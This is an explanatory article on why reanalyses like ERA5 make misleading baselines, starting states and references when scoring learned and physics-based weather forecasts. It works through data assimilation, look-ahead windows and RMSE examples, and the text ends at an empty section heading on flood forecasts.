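# Reanalysis and Forecast Skill: Why Data That Already Contain the Observations Make a Misleading Baseline

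## Forecasts, analyses and reanalyses

A weather forecast is an estimate of the weather at a future time, made without observations from that time. An analysis is an estimate of the state of the atmosphere at one time. A forecasting centre produces it by correcting a short model forecast with observations, and normally starts its next forecast from it. A reanalysis is a long series of analyses of the past, which a centre makes afterwards with one fixed model and method. The three differ in which observations went into them, but all consist of values of temperature, wind, pressure and humidity on a grid, so a researcher can load any of them into the same program and compute its error in the same way.

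That difference matters when researchers judge learned forecasters, which are models fitted to past data by machine learning. These are usually compared with HRES, the high-resolution single forecast that the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) produces with its physics-based model, the Integrated Forecasting System (IFS). *WeatherBench 2* (Rasp, Hoyer and colleagues, 2023), a public benchmark for global forecasts, reported that learned forecasters such as Pangu-Weather and GraphCast had overtaken HRES on many measures. Researchers trained most of the learned models in that benchmark on one reanalysis, ECMWF's ERA5, started their forecasts from it and treated it as the truth when scoring them. A learned forecaster's measured advantage therefore depends partly on which stages of the comparison use the reanalysis.

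### One noon, four products

Every analysis comes from data assimilation. A forecasting centre takes a short forecast started from the previous analysis and corrects it with new observations, weighting each according to its expected error. The model supplies values where there were no instruments, which is why ECMWF's *Fact sheet* on reanalysis refers to "maps without gaps". Older observations also influence each analysis, because it builds on a forecast from the one before.

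Take noon on a given Tuesday, in Coordinated Universal Time (UTC). At least four products contain an estimate of the weather at that moment.

One is a forecast of Tuesday's weather that ECMWF started from its analysis of noon on the previous Thursday. The newest observations it uses were made a few hours after that noon, so it includes no measurements from Friday through Monday. Under the delivery schedule that ECMWF published in May 2026, a noon analysis reaches users at 17:40 UTC and the forecast from AIFS, ECMWF's own machine-learning model, follows between 17:45 and 19:34, so the forecast is complete by Thursday evening. Any error in the Thursday analysis can grow for five days.

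A forecast started at noon on Monday uses the same model and rules as one started the previous Thursday, but it draws on four more days of observations. If a storm formed over the Atlantic on Saturday, Monday's analysis already contains it, with roughly the right position and depth. In Thursday's forecast, the model had to produce the storm from the conditions that preceded it.

ECMWF makes its operational analysis of Tuesday noon on Tuesday afternoon, under a deadline, to start its next forecast. The analysis uses observations from the hours before noon through a few hours after it. *Continuous data assimilation for the IFS*, by Lean, Bonavita and colleagues, describes the compromise that the deadline forces. Users expect the forecast at a fixed time, so waiting longer for late observations leaves less time for the computation. A thermometer reading from Tuesday noon that arrives too late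 does not enter this analysis.

ERA5's estimate for the same noon comes later still. ECMWF explains that because a reanalysis has no forecast to issue, there is more time to collect observations and, for the more distant past, to use improved versions of the original records. According to ECMWF's documentation, ERA5 can use observations up to 21 UTC on Tuesday evening for its Tuesday noon estimate. Snell (2026) reports in *ERA5T reanalysis data now available for direct delivery to users* that a preliminary version appears five days behind real time, which is Sunday in this example. The final version follows two to three months after the date it describes.

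| Estimate of Tuesday noon | Latest observations behind it | Lead time | First available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast from Thursday noon | A few hours after noon on Thursday | 120 hours | Thursday evening |
| Forecast from Monday noon | A few hours after noon on Monday | 24 hours | Monday evening |
| Operational analysis | A few hours after noon on Tuesday | None | Tuesday, 17:40 UTC |
| ERA5 reanalysis | 21 UTC on Tuesday | None | The following Sunday, in preliminary form |

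ERA5 has a coarser grid than HRES, with a spacing of about 31 kilometres against about 9, and its model dates from 2016, but it has the advantage of using more information. *Deep Learning for Day Forecasts from Sparse Observations* (2023), the paper on the learned forecaster MetNet-3, likewise notes that a reanalysis uses information from before, during and after the moment it describes.

### How researchers score a forecast

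The starting state of a forecast is the analysis or reanalysis from which it is run. Lead time is the interval between the forecast's nominal start and its valid time, the moment it describes. The start is nominal because some of the observations in the starting analysis were made a few hours after it, as the table shows.

To score a forecast, a researcher compares it with a reference, a data set treated as the truth. The reference can be station readings, an operational analysis or a reanalysis. None of these matches the truth exactly, because a thermometer measures only one spot, with some error, and an analysis depends partly on the model that produced it.

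The researcher also needs a baseline, whose score a forecaster must beat. HRES is the usual one in global forecasting. A much weaker one is climatology, the average weather for the date and hour, which WeatherBench 2 calculates over 1990 to 2019, according to Google Research's *FAQ*. Reference and baseline are easy to confuse when both come from ECMWF. The researcher measures each forecaster's error against the reference, then compares it with the baseline's error to judge whether it is good.

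The most common measure of error is the root mean square error, or RMSE. For N pairs of forecast and reference values it is

RMSE = √[ (1/N) × Σ (forecast − reference)² ]

For global forecasts, the sum runs over grid points and dates, with each grid point weighted by the area of its cell because the cells of a latitude–longitude grid shrink towards the poles. Researchers compute the RMSE separately for each variable and lead time.

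The skill score then compares the forecaster with the baseline:

skill = 1 − (RMSE of the forecaster ÷ RMSE of the baseline)

Suppose a forecaster's temperature errors on four days are 0.5, 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5 °C. The squared errors average 2.25, so the RMSE is 1.5 °C. The baseline's errors on the same days are 1, 2, 2 and 4 °C. Their squares average 6.25, so its RMSE is 2.5 °C. The skill score is 1 − 1.5/2.5 = 0.4, which means the forecaster's RMSE is 40% smaller than the baseline's. A perfect forecaster would score 1, a tie would score 0, and a negative score would mean the baseline was better. The scorecards in WeatherBench 2 show the same comparison with the sign reversed, as a percentage difference in RMSE from HRES.

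How informative a skill score is depends on its baseline. In this example, the same forecasts would score higher against climatology and lower against a more accurate baseline.

### A curve and a single number

A forecast system's error grows with lead time until the forecast is no better than climatology. A reanalysis has no lead time, so it gives one estimate for each moment, and the error of that estimate is the same whether a forecast for that moment was made six hours or ten days ahead. A single reanalysis score therefore cannot represent a forecast's error at any lead time.

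*A Station-Based Evaluation of Machine Learning-based Weather Forecasting Models in Northern Norway* (Chen, Uebbing and colleagues, 2026) compared wind speed forecasts from HRES and two learned forecasters, GraphCast and FourCastNet 3, with measurements from 12 weather stations over the years 2016 to 2022. Each forecast started at midnight UTC, and the researchers checked it every six hours out to 72 hours. The RMSE of the three forecasters rose from about 2.7–2.8 metres per second at six hours to 3.1–3.2 at 72 hours. For context, Chen and colleagues also scored ERA5 against the stations, and its RMSE was 2.71.

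ERA5 has only one score because each station reading could be compared with only one ERA5 value. A noon reading, for example, could be compared with three forecasts, with lead times of 12, 36 and 60 hours. Each forecaster therefore has 366,585 pairs, while ERA5 has 122,615, about a third as many.

The gap of 0.18 between HRES's RMSE of 2.89 and ERA5's 2.71 depends on the lead times the researchers chose, because HRES's figure is an average over all of them. It would have been lower if they had stopped at 24 hours and higher if they had gone on to ten days, while ERA5's would have stayed the same. ERA5's RMSE is also not a limit on how well anyone could forecast the wind. CARRA1, a regional Arctic reanalysis with a grid spacing of about 2.5 kilometres, had an RMSE of 2.41 at the same stations, an improvement that Chen and colleagues attribute to its finer grid.

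The skill score makes the problem worse, because a ratio of errors doesn't show that the reanalysis has no lead time. Suppose a learned forecaster has an RMSE of 1.5 °C at one day and 3 °C at five days, while a physics-based forecast has 2.5 °C and 5 °C. Against the physics-based forecast, the learned forecaster has a skill of 0.4 at both lead times. If a reanalysis with an RMSE of 1 °C is used in the denominator instead, the skill becomes −0.5 at one day and −2 at five days. The learned forecaster then seems to fail, and to fail worse at the longer lead time, although it beat the only actual forecast it was compared with by the same proportion at both.

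Assigning the reanalysis a lead time of zero does not make it a fair baseline, because a forecast at lead zero is just its starting state, before the model has predicted anything. ERA5's state for noon also draws on observations that no operational forecast started then could have used.

### Three roles for a reanalysis

Reanalyses are used throughout this field because learned forecasters are trained on them. Training requires a very large number of examples of one atmospheric state turning into the next, with every variable present at every grid point, and raw observations are too scattered and irregular to supply these directly. ERA5 provides hourly states from 1940 onwards, consistent across variables and free to use, and ECMWF's *Reanalysis* (2026) reports that most of the learned weather models now available were trained on it. Its successor, ERA6, is in production, but ECMWF does not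 expect to publish the first part until late 2027.

A comparison can still be fair when the forecaster was trained on a reanalysis. The distortion comes from using the reanalysis to test the finished forecaster, which researchers do in three ways, each distorting the result differently.

*Competitor.* The reanalysis is used as the baseline, as in the temperature example above. It has already been corrected with observations from the time being forecast, so the learned forecaster usually looks worse than it is.

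Some comparisons start the learned forecaster from a reanalysis and its physics-based rival from an operational analysis. This tends to favor the learned forecaster, because a reanalysis contains later and more complete observations than were available in time to issue the forecast. Rasp, Hoyer and colleagues list this among the caveats of their benchmark. *HealDA* (2026), a paper on replacing the analysis step with machine learning, points out that most learned forecasters need some analysis to start from. Whoever runs the test chooses between a reanalysis and an operational analysis. A few newer systems depend less on an analysis. *WeatherNext 3* (Rasp, Babenko and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google system that takes in satellite images alongside an analysis, and ECMWF is testing a system, AI-DOP, that forecasts directly from observations.

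When a reanalysis is treated as the truth, forecasts score better the more closely they resemble it. A model trained on ERA5 tends to reproduce ERA5's systematic errors along with the weather, and scoring against ERA5 counts those errors as accuracy. HRES doesn't get this advantage, and it has an error even at lead zero because its starting state differs from ERA5's. In the Norwegian study, HRES had the lowest overall RMSE of the three forecasting systems when scored against the stations and the highest when scored against ERA5. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) acknowledges the objection to scoring against ERA5 and repeats part of its evaluation with operational analyses as the reference.

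A single test can involve more than one of these roles. A learned forecaster that starts from ERA5 and is scored against it may benefit from both choices, and its RMSE alone is not enough to tell how much each contributed.

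## How observations enter a reanalysis

The advantage of a reanalysis over a forecast of the same moment depends on how much weight the reanalysis gives each measurement and how late a measurement can come and still be used.

### Correcting a single temperature

Suppose a short forecast from the previous analysis gives an air temperature of 12.0 °C at a weather station. Meteorologists call this prior estimate the background. Its error variance, the average squared error of such forecasts, is 1.0, so it is typically wrong by about 1 °C. The station's thermometer reads 10.0 °C and has an error variance of 0.25, so it is typically wrong by about 0.5 °C.

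Data assimilation combines the two. The weight on the observation is the background's share of the total error variance:

weight = 1.0 / (1.0 + 0.25) = 0.8

The analysis therefore lies 80% of the way from the background to the observation, and its own error variance shrinks accordingly:

analysis = 12.0 + 0.8 × (10.0 − 12.0) = 10.4 °C

error variance = (1 − 0.8) × 1.0 = 0.2

The analysis is more accurate than the forecast and slightly more accurate than the thermometer. This requires the two errors to be independent and the assumed variances to be correct. If the centre wrongly assumed a variance of 0.25 for the forecast, the weight would be 0.5 and the analysis 11.0 °C. The analysis would then have a true error variance of about 0.31, larger than the thermometer's.

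For the whole atmosphere, ECMWF's *IFS Documentation* (2024) gives the same rule in matrix form:

correction = B Hᵀ (H B Hᵀ + R)⁻¹ d

Here d is the list of differences between the observations and the background. B contains the error variances and covariances of the background, and R contains those of the observations. H converts model values into whatever the instrument measures, such as the radiation reaching a satellite. With one thermometer, H is 1, B is 1.0 and R is 0.25, so the weight is again 0.8.

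The covariances in B let an observation correct the background in places that have no instrument. Suppose the background is 11.0 °C in a nearby valley without a station, and the background error there has a covariance of 0.5 with the background error at the station. The correction in the valley is 0.5/1.25 × (−2.0) = −0.8 °C, so the analysis is 10.2 °C.

ECMWF has to estimate B because nobody can measure the background's errors everywhere. *Reanalysis methods at ECMWF* (Bell, 2026) describes how ECMWF did this for ERA5. It ran ten assimilations at half ERA5's resolution, with small random changes to the observations and the model, and used the spread among them as a measure of the error on a given day. It then blended this estimate with a long-term average error, which it changed as the observing network improved.

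### Fitting one trajectory to many hours

In the thermometer example, the forecast and the reading describe the same moment. But most real observations now arrive in a nearly continuous stream from satellites and aircraft, as Lean, Hólm and colleagues (2020) point out in *Continuous data assimilation for global numerical weather prediction*. To combine them, ECMWF uses four-dimensional variational assimilation (4D-Var), in which the fourth dimension is time.

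4D-Var works with a trajectory, the sequence of states that the model produces from one initial state. It takes all the observations in a time window and adjusts the state at the start of the window until the resulting trajectory fits both them and the background as well as possible. The best initial state x₀ is the one that minimises

J(x₀) = ½ (x₀ − x_b)ᵀ B⁻¹ (x₀ − x_b) + ½ Σₖ (yₖ − Gₖ(x₀))ᵀ Rₖ⁻¹ (yₖ − Gₖ(x₀))

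The first term penalizes departures from the background x_b, and the second penalizes misfit to the observations yₖ in each part k of the window. Gₖ runs the model forward from the initial state to that part of the window and computes what the instruments would have measured there. For the single thermometer, J is 8 at the background's 12.0 °C and 2 at the observed 10.0 °C. It reaches its minimum of 1.6 at 10.4 °C, so both methods give the same answer.

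The difference appears when an observation comes later than the state it corrects. Suppose no instrument measures a parcel of air at noon, but the wind carries it to a station by 21 UTC. The model puts the parcel at 12.0 °C at both times, with an error variance of 1.0 at noon, and the station measures 10.0 °C with a variance of 0.25. If the parcel keeps its temperature on the way, a trajectory that fits the 21 UTC reading must also be colder at noon, and the noon analysis is again 10.4 °C.

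Errors in the atmosphere often grow with time, which can make a later observation more informative. If any error at noon doubles by 21 UTC, the best fit is 11.06 °C at noon and 10.12 °C in the evening. The error variance at noon falls to about 0.06, lower than the 0.2 that a thermometer on the spot would have given, because the error is larger by evening and can be measured more precisely. Lean and colleagues likewise consider observations near the end of a window especially valuable, partly because the background's errors have had the most time to grow by then.

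In its basic form, 4D-Var assumes that the model is perfect within the assimilation window. If the model carries the air incorrectly from noon to evening, a good evening observation can lead to a wrong correction at noon.

ECMWF cannot solve for the minimum in one step, because the initial state consists of about a billion numbers. Its forecasting system first runs the full model through the window and compares the result with the observations. It then uses a simplified, coarser version of the model to find a correction to the initial state. The system adds the correction and repeats the cycle. The 2024 documentation specifies four rounds.

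### Look-ahead at each hour

ERA5 divides the day into two windows, 21 to 09 UTC and 09 to 21 UTC. ECMWF's forecasting system uses the same windows for its 12-hour assimilation. All the states within a window come from a single fit, so an observation from the window's last minutes can influence every one of them.

The look-ahead of an estimate is the number of hours past its valid time from which it draws observations. For ERA5, it is the time from the valid time to the end of the assimilation window. In the window from 21 to 09 UTC, the look-ahead is nine hours for the 00 UTC estimate and three hours for the 06 UTC estimate.

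| Valid time | ERA5 window | ERA5 look-ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 00 UTC | 21–09 UTC | 9 hours |
| 06 UTC | 21–09 UTC | 3 hours |
| 12 UTC | 09–21 UTC | 9 hours |
| 18 UTC | 09–21 UTC | 3 hours |

ERA5 also has states for the hours in between, and their look-ahead falls steadily from 11 hours at 10 UTC to one hour at 20 UTC. Learned forecasters usually work in six-hour steps, so the look-ahead alternates between nine and three hours, which can leave a saw-tooth pattern in scores against ERA5.

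The operational analysis is usually said to include observations made up to about three hours after the analysis time. This figure comes from the schedule in ECMWF's *Early delivery suite*, under which the midnight analysis used observations from 21:01 to 03:00 UTC and ignored any that arrived after 04:00. Magnusson (2025), in *Machine Learning in NWP*, still gives three hours for ECMWF's current forecasts. By that figure, ERA5 includes six more hours of observations than the operational analysis at 00 and 12 UTC, and no extra hours at 06 and 18 UTC.

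For midnight, however, the three-hour look-ahead has been out of date since 11 June 2019, when ECMWF lengthened the window of this analysis from six hours to eight, so that it now ends at 05 UTC, and began adding new observations while the computation was running. According to Lean and colleagues, the last observations enter at about 04:25, so the actual look-ahead is nearly four and a half hours. If the noon analysis follows the same schedule twelve hours later, ERA5's look-ahead at 00 and 12 UTC is about four and a half hours longer than that of these analyses, not six.

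The change added roughly 10% more observations to the analysis, most of them from near the end of the window. Coverage in the final half hour is sparse because an observation has to reach ECMWF within 25 minutes to be included. Most of the data therefore still end at about three hours, but HRES has a shorter look-ahead in tests on dates before June 2019 than in tests on later dates.

The exact figure for late 2026 is less certain. Zaplotnik and Orlandi (2025), in *Towards higher spatial and temporal resolution data assimilation in ECMWF IFS*, list the eight-hour window as the standard configuration in April 2025. They also tested an "extending window", in which ECMWF would produce successive analyses from the first five, eight and twelve hours of observations. ECMWF (2025) planned this method for Cycle 50r1, the forecasting system version that went into operation on 12 May 2026. If ECMWF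 adopted the method, a forecast's look-ahead depends on which of the successive analyses it started from.

ECMWF also makes a second operational analysis with the same 12-hour windows as ERA5. For this one, it waits four more hours after the end of the window for late data. That is too long for the main forecast, which starts from the earlier analysis. The second analysis supplies the background for the next cycle, so the late observations influence that cycle too. Since Cycle 47r1 the two analyses have formed a single sequence, as Hólm, Lang and colleagues explain in *Continuous long-window data assimilation*. The early analysis provides a better first guess for the later one, which adds the remaining hours of observations.

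Researchers who download an "operational analysis" therefore need to check which one they have. A keyword in the archive gives the number of hours from the analysis time to the end of the assimilation window. In ECMWF's example, the value for a midnight analysis is nine. That analysis has the same look-ahead as ERA5, even though it comes from the operational system.

### Observations that arrive late

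A long window helps only if the observations made during it arrive in time. Many low-orbit satellites can transmit their data only when they pass over one of a few receiving stations near the poles. An observation made at 02 UTC can therefore fall well inside the window for midnight but arrive too late for the operational analysis.

Lean and colleagues measured the effect of the deadline in an experiment covering December 2017 to February 2018. They compared a real-time system with an offline one that waited for every observation up to the end of the window, as a reanalysis can. Each extra round of computation took 20 minutes, so the real-time system had to stop accepting new data earlier to make time for it. The real-time system's short forecasts fitted observations best with three rounds, because beyond that the lost data did more harm than the extra computation did good. The offline system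 continued to improve up to about six rounds.

They then let the real-time system take in new observations between rounds, the method ECMWF adopted in 2019. Its analyses were nearly as good as those of the offline system. For observations that arrive by the end of the window, the deadline therefore now does little to reduce the quality of the operational analysis. ERA5, whose preliminary version appears five days later, still benefits from a longer window and from data that arrive later.

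In the same experiment, however, the system assimilated only about 7% of the available observations. It rejected some as unreliable and thinned out others because neighbouring satellite measurements tend to share the same errors.

### An older model on a coarser grid

ERA5 uses more observations than the operational analysis but is not better in every respect. It uses the model and assimilation method of IFS Cycle 41r2, and one cell of its 31-kilometre grid covers roughly the area of twelve HRES cells. Averaging over such a cell can erase a narrow valley or the core of a hurricane.

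ECMWF deliberately keeps the model fixed in a reanalysis. Its operational system, by contrast, changes once or twice a year, and each change can produce a jump in the record that looks like a change in the weather. According to Bell, the operational grid in 1985 had a spacing of about 100 kilometres. A learned forecaster trained on the operational archive would learn from a mixture of these systems, whereas ERA5 uses one system throughout.

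Because ERA5 still uses Cycle 41r2, it falls further behind the operational system every year. Many upgrades since that cycle have improved how the operational system represents clouds, convection, snow and the ocean, and how it uses satellite data. When a test compares a forecast started from ERA5 with one started from the operational analysis, the operational system's decade of upgrades partly offsets ERA5's extra hours of observations.

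Recent comparisons may also use the name "control forecast" for what older ones call HRES. The control is the unperturbed member of ECMWF's ensemble, a set of forecasts with slightly different initial conditions. Chevallier, Clare and Lang (2026) explain in *IFS Cycle 50r1 and AIFS v2* that the control and HRES had become identical under the previous cycle. Since Cycle 50r1, ECMWF has produced only the control.

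### Quality by variable

ERA5 is most accurate for temperature, wind and pressure well above the ground. Satellites, aircraft and balloons measure these extensively, and 4D-Var uses the measurements directly. The number of observations in ERA5 rose from about 17,000 a day in 1940 to 26 million a day in 2021, and the spread among its ten assimilations shrank as the network grew. Hersbach notes in *The ERA5 reanalysis* that ten-day forecasts started from ERA5 have much less skill in the Southern Hemisphere before 1979, when satellite data were scarce.

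Even in the satellite era, ERA5 was about 0.4 °C too cold in the lower stratosphere, roughly the layer above the cruising altitude of airliners, from 2000 to 2006. An error of that size matters little for one day's weather but a great deal for a long-term average. The model had a cold bias there, and an estimate of B based on later conditions put too much weight on the background. ERA5's correction for systematic errors in satellite readings also attributed part of the model's bias to the instruments. ECMWF recomputed the period with an older estimate of B and released the result as ERA5.1.

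Weather stations measure air temperature at a height of 2 metres, but ERA5 does not use these readings in 4D-Var. A separate, simpler analysis uses them afterwards to adjust the 2-metre temperature field, much as in the thermometer example. Similar procedures handle 2-metre humidity, snow and soil temperature. A station reading can therefore improve ERA5's temperature at the station without correcting the wind or the air above it. The look-ahead in the table comes from the 4D-Var window, so it does not apply to 2-metre temperature in the same way.

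Hills, coasts and buildings also make conditions near the ground vary over distances far smaller than 31 kilometres, which is why the finer CARRA1 reanalysis did better at the Norwegian stations.

The operational system has since begun to use 2-metre temperatures in 4D-Var, starting with Cycle 49r1 in November 2024, and ECMWF reports a strong improvement in short-range temperature forecasts. At first it could use readings from only the first six hours of the window. Polichtchouk, Massart and Kipling (2025), in *Upgrade to IFS Cycle 50r1*, describe a correction for model bias near the ground that allows the system to use readings from all twelve hours.

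Precipitation is the weakest case, because ERA5's rainfall comes from short model forecasts rather than from an analysis. The forecasts start from the reanalysis at 06 and 18 UTC, and each supplies the next twelve hours of rain. ERA5 does not correct the result with rain gauge data. Its rain for the hour before 18 UTC comes from the forecast started at 06 UTC, which uses observations only up to 09 UTC. ERA5 therefore has no look-ahead for that hour, and the newest observations behind it are eight to nine hours old.

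Comparing a learned forecaster with ERA5's rainfall thus means comparing it with another forecast, though one with a very short lead time. Using ERA5's rainfall as the reference is even riskier, because a forecaster can then score well by reproducing the rainfall of a 2016 model, including showers that did not occur.

### ERA6 and a reanalysis learned from observations

ERA6 will remove some of these weaknesses. It has a grid spacing of 14 kilometres, runs on Cycle 49r2 and will use 2-metre temperatures in 4D-Var. It no longer assumes the model is perfect in the stratosphere, which should reduce biases like the one that led to ERA5.1. ECMWF gives an early example from Storm Egon, which crossed the English Channel in January 2017. The strongest observed gust was 40.6 metres per second, compared with 38.7 in ERA6 and 32.7 in ERA5.

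The first data released will cover 2007 onwards. ECMWF is running the series in parallel ten-year blocks, each of which takes slightly more than a year to produce.

ECMWF has also tried a reanalysis without 4D-Var. Its researchers trained AIFS-DOP, a version of the centre's machine-learning forecaster, directly on observations and used it to reconstruct the weather from 1981 to 2022. Meteorological Technology International reports that the computation took one working day. The reconstruction describes the atmosphere every six hours on a grid with a spacing of about 112 kilometres. Its upper-level wind errors were close to ERA5's at the same resolution, but its hurricanes were too weak and its dry regions too humid. ECMWF presents it as a complement to ERA5 and ERA6, which the centre still regards as the basis for training data.

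## Treating a reanalysis as a competing forecast

Researchers who score forecasts against weather stations rather than a reanalysis can easily score ERA5 as another competitor, since it covers the same places and hours. This comparison is misleading, even though ERA5's general accuracy makes it seem like a demanding baseline. It makes a learned forecaster look much worse than it is at long lead times, and can make one trained on station readings look much better than it is.

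### Different lead times

In an invented example, a researcher scores a reanalysis, a physics-based forecast and a learned forecast against temperature readings from the same stations. The reanalysis has an RMSE of 1.8 °C, and the forecasts' errors grow with lead time.

| Lead time | Physics-based forecast | Learned forecast | Learned forecast against the reanalysis | Learned forecast against the physics-based one |
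|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 1.9 °C | 1.7 °C | 6% better | 11% better |
| 3 days | 2.3 °C | 2.1 °C | 17% worse | 9% better |
| 5 days | 3.0 °C | 2.7 °C | 50% worse | 10% better |

Compared with the reanalysis, the learned forecaster seems to start well and then fail, although it is about 10% better than the physics-based forecast throughout. The physics-based forecast also falls behind the reanalysis, going from 6% worse at one day to 67% worse at five days.

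The 6% advantage at one day is no better as evidence. A forecast can match stations more closely than a reanalysis because it has a finer grid or smaller local biases, even if it contains less information about that day's weather. If the researcher had picked a reanalysis with an RMSE of 1.6 °C, the advantage would have disappeared without any change in the forecast.

The Norwegian wind study shows the same dependence in real data. Averaged over lead times from 6 to 72 hours, HRES's RMSE was 7% higher than ERA5's, GraphCast's was 8% higher and FourCastNet 3's was 9% higher. Their RMSEs were 20%, 22% and 23% higher than that of CARRA1, the finer Arctic reanalysis. Chen and colleagues drew their conclusions from comparing the forecasts at equal lead times, where the two learned forecasters were only about 2% behind HRES.

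A reanalysis may also have used the same readings it is scored against, which a forecast issued days earlier could not have done. According to *Error in ERA5 2m Temperature identified using GraphCast* (2026), station readings enter ERA5's 2-metre temperature at 00, 06, 12 and 18 UTC.

The thermometer example from the previous section shows how large the effect can be. The error variances were 1.0 for the background and 0.25 for the thermometer, so the two typically differ by √1.25, or about 1.12 °C. The correction leaves only a fifth of that difference, so the analysis would have an RMSE of 0.22 °C against that thermometer. Against a second, equally accurate thermometer at the same place, whose reading the analysis had not used, the RMSE would be √(0.2 + 0.25), or 0.67 °C, which is three times as large. The effect in ERA5 is probably weaker, because one value has to represent a large grid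 cell and cannot fit every station inside it.

### A reanalysis that is easy to beat

In the second invented example, comparison with the reanalysis instead exaggerates a forecaster's advantage. Researchers train a forecaster directly on station readings, and its one-day temperature forecasts have an RMSE of 1.4 °C, 22% lower than the reanalysis's 1.8 °C. They then correct the physics-based forecast from the first example by subtracting its average past error at each station. This reduces its one-day RMSE from 1.9 to 1.45 °C, so the learned forecaster's RMSE is only 3% lower.

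Most of the 22% therefore comes from a mismatch between grid and station, such as a difference in height. Air temperature typically falls by about 6.5 °C per kilometre of height, so a station 200 metres above the average height of its grid cell will usually be more than a degree colder than the grid value. A model trained on station readings can learn this difference without becoming better at predicting the weather.

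The correction in the example corresponds to a typical local bias of √(1.9² − 1.45²), or about 1.2 °C. If the reanalysis has the same bias, subtracting that bias would reduce the reanalysis RMSE from 1.8 to about 1.3 °C, which is again lower than the learned forecaster's.

*Partial recovery of meter-scale surface weather* (Giezendanner, Yang and colleagues, 2026) shows how large this kind of margin can be, although the study involves no forecasting. The researchers trained a model called Marmot to estimate current conditions between weather stations in the contiguous United States. Marmot combines simultaneous readings from other stations with ERA5 and satellite-derived data on the land surface. They trained it on data from 2020 to 2022 and tested it on data from 2023, at stations in grid cells excluded from training. They compared it with ERA5, a statistically corrected version of ERA5,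 interpolation between stations, and the analysis of HRRR, a US regional weather model with a 3-kilometre grid.

| Variable | Marmot's error reduction against ERA5 | Against the strongest baseline | Strongest baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature | 43% | 18% | HRRR analysis |
| Dewpoint (a measure of humidity) | 40% | 28% | Interpolation between stations |
| Wind | 41% | 11% | Interpolation between stations |

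None of the 43% can come from foresight, since Marmot estimates the present. Giezendanner and colleagues also added Marmot's sources of information one at a time, starting from interpolation between stations. A learned version of that interpolation reduced the error by 7%, averaged over the three variables. Adding the height difference between stations reduced it by another 13%, detailed land-surface data by 4%, and ERA5 by just 1%. The statistically corrected ERA5 was only slightly better than the original, so correcting a reanalysis doesn't always make it a strong baseline.

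For wind, even a forecast made without a model can be more accurate than an analysis. Yang, Giezendanner and colleagues (2024), in *Local Off-Grid Weather Forecasting with Multi-Modal Earth Observation Data*, tested forecasts for 358 stations in the northeastern United States at lead times from 1 to 48 hours. One baseline was persistence, which repeats a station's latest reading as the forecast. Their best model had an average wind error of 0.48 metres per second, 49% lower than persistence and 80% lower than the HRRR analysis for the hour being forecast. These percentages imply errors of about 0.94 for persistence and 2.4 for the analysis, so a station's earlier reading was a much better guide to its wind than the analysis. For temperature, persistence did far worse than the analysis, because temperature depends more on the large-scale weather.

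Yang and colleagues state that their ERA5 and HRRR analysis baselines use "future (re)analysis as forecasts". Their best model also received the HRRR analysis as an input, up to and including the hour it was predicting, so it could not have produced its forecasts in real time. When they gave the model actual HRRR forecasts instead, its errors were larger than with either the HRRR analysis or ERA5. Without the learned model, HRRR forecasts also matched the stations less well than the HRRR analysis or ERA5 did, even though ERA5 has a much coarser grid.

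One way to separate local fit from forecasting skill is to compare two outputs from the same forecaster. In their evaluation of WeatherNext 3, Rasp and colleagues did this with one output trained on station readings and another trained on a gridded analysis. They scored both at equal lead times on stations they had kept out of training, and adjusted the gridded temperatures for height. Because the forecaster is the same, a gap between the two scores mainly reflects how well each output represents conditions at a station.

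### The MADIS2020 comparison

In an early study of learned forecasters, *Verification against in-situ observations for Data-Driven Weather Prediction*, Ramavajjala and Mitra (2023) compared ERA5 directly with two forecasts. They wanted to know whether learned forecasters' advantage when scored against ERA5 would hold against real measurements. They built a data set, MADIS2020, from an archive of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA). It contains more than 700 million hourly observations from 2020, from airports and weather station networks around the world. The main variables are temperature, dewpoint and wind speed.

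The learned forecaster was a version of FourCastNet, a predecessor of the model in the Norwegian study. Ramavajjala and Mitra trained it themselves, adding dewpoint and a second model that made hourly steps. They ran 48-hour forecasts and compared them with archived forecasts from ECMWF's IFS, interpolating both from the same 0.25-degree grid to the stations. FourCastNet had beaten the IFS on temperature, dewpoint and wind when scored against ERA5, but the two had almost the same error against the stations in every region and at every lead time.

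ERA5's own error was close to both. In their charts, ERA5's RMSE for the 24 hours of the day stands beside the RMSE of the forecasts over 48 hours. A reader could take this to mean that two-day forecasts had become as good as a reanalysis, or that ERA5 was a poor record of the weather. The mismatch between grid and station offers a simpler explanation. If it is independent of the error in the grid value itself, the two combine as

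(RMSE against stations)² = (grid–station mismatch)² + (error of the grid value)²

Suppose the mismatch is 2.0 °C for every product, and the grid values are wrong by 0.5 °C in ERA5 and by 1.0 °C in a two-day forecast. The RMSE against the stations is then 2.06 °C for ERA5 and 2.24 °C for the forecast. The forecast's grid-value error is twice as large as ERA5's, but its RMSE is only 9% higher.

In some regions, including South America, ERA5 matched the stations less well than the IFS forecast did, even though ERA5 had used observations from the hours being forecast and the IFS forecast had not. The 2020 IFS's newer model and finer native grid may explain the difference. ERA5's temperature and dewpoint errors were larger in Asia and the Global South than elsewhere, while its wind errors varied less between regions.

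For precipitation, the measure can mislead as well as the baseline. Ramavajjala and Mitra found that a forecast of no rain, everywhere and always, had the lowest RMSE, and they concluded that RMSE is unsuitable for precipitation. RMSE counts a misplaced shower twice, once where rain was forecast but did not fall and once where it fell but was not forecast. Suppose 6 millimetres fall at one of ten stations and a forecast puts the shower over the next station. That forecast has two errors of 6 millimetres and an RMSE of 2.7 millimetres. A forecast of no rain has only one such error and an RMSE of 1.9 millimetres. A forecast could therefore beat both ERA5 and the IFS on RMSE without containing any information about the weather.

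FourCastNet should have started from the same operational analysis as the IFS, but downloading those analyses took too long. Ramavajjala and Mitra instead used the average of ERA5's ensemble, which is smoother than ERA5's main product and has a grid spacing of 63 kilometres instead of 31. Forecast quality dropped noticeably, and they treated the drop as an imitation of operational conditions. But the ensemble average still includes ERA5's later observations. It may have reduced FourCastNet's skill more or less than a real operational analysis would have, so the tie with the IFS is only approximate.

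The researchers also used ERA5 to remove faulty readings, discarding temperatures and dewpoints more than 20 °C from its value. This caps ERA5's error at 20 °C but not the forecasts' errors. Few valid readings are likely to differ that much, so the effect is probably small. The data cover a single year, with far more stations in North America and Europe than in the Global South, and the learned forecaster is several generations old. The study is still useful, mainly as an early demonstration that a lead over the IFS can disappear when forecasts are scored against weather stations instead of ERA5.

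### Flood forecasts against a river reanalysis

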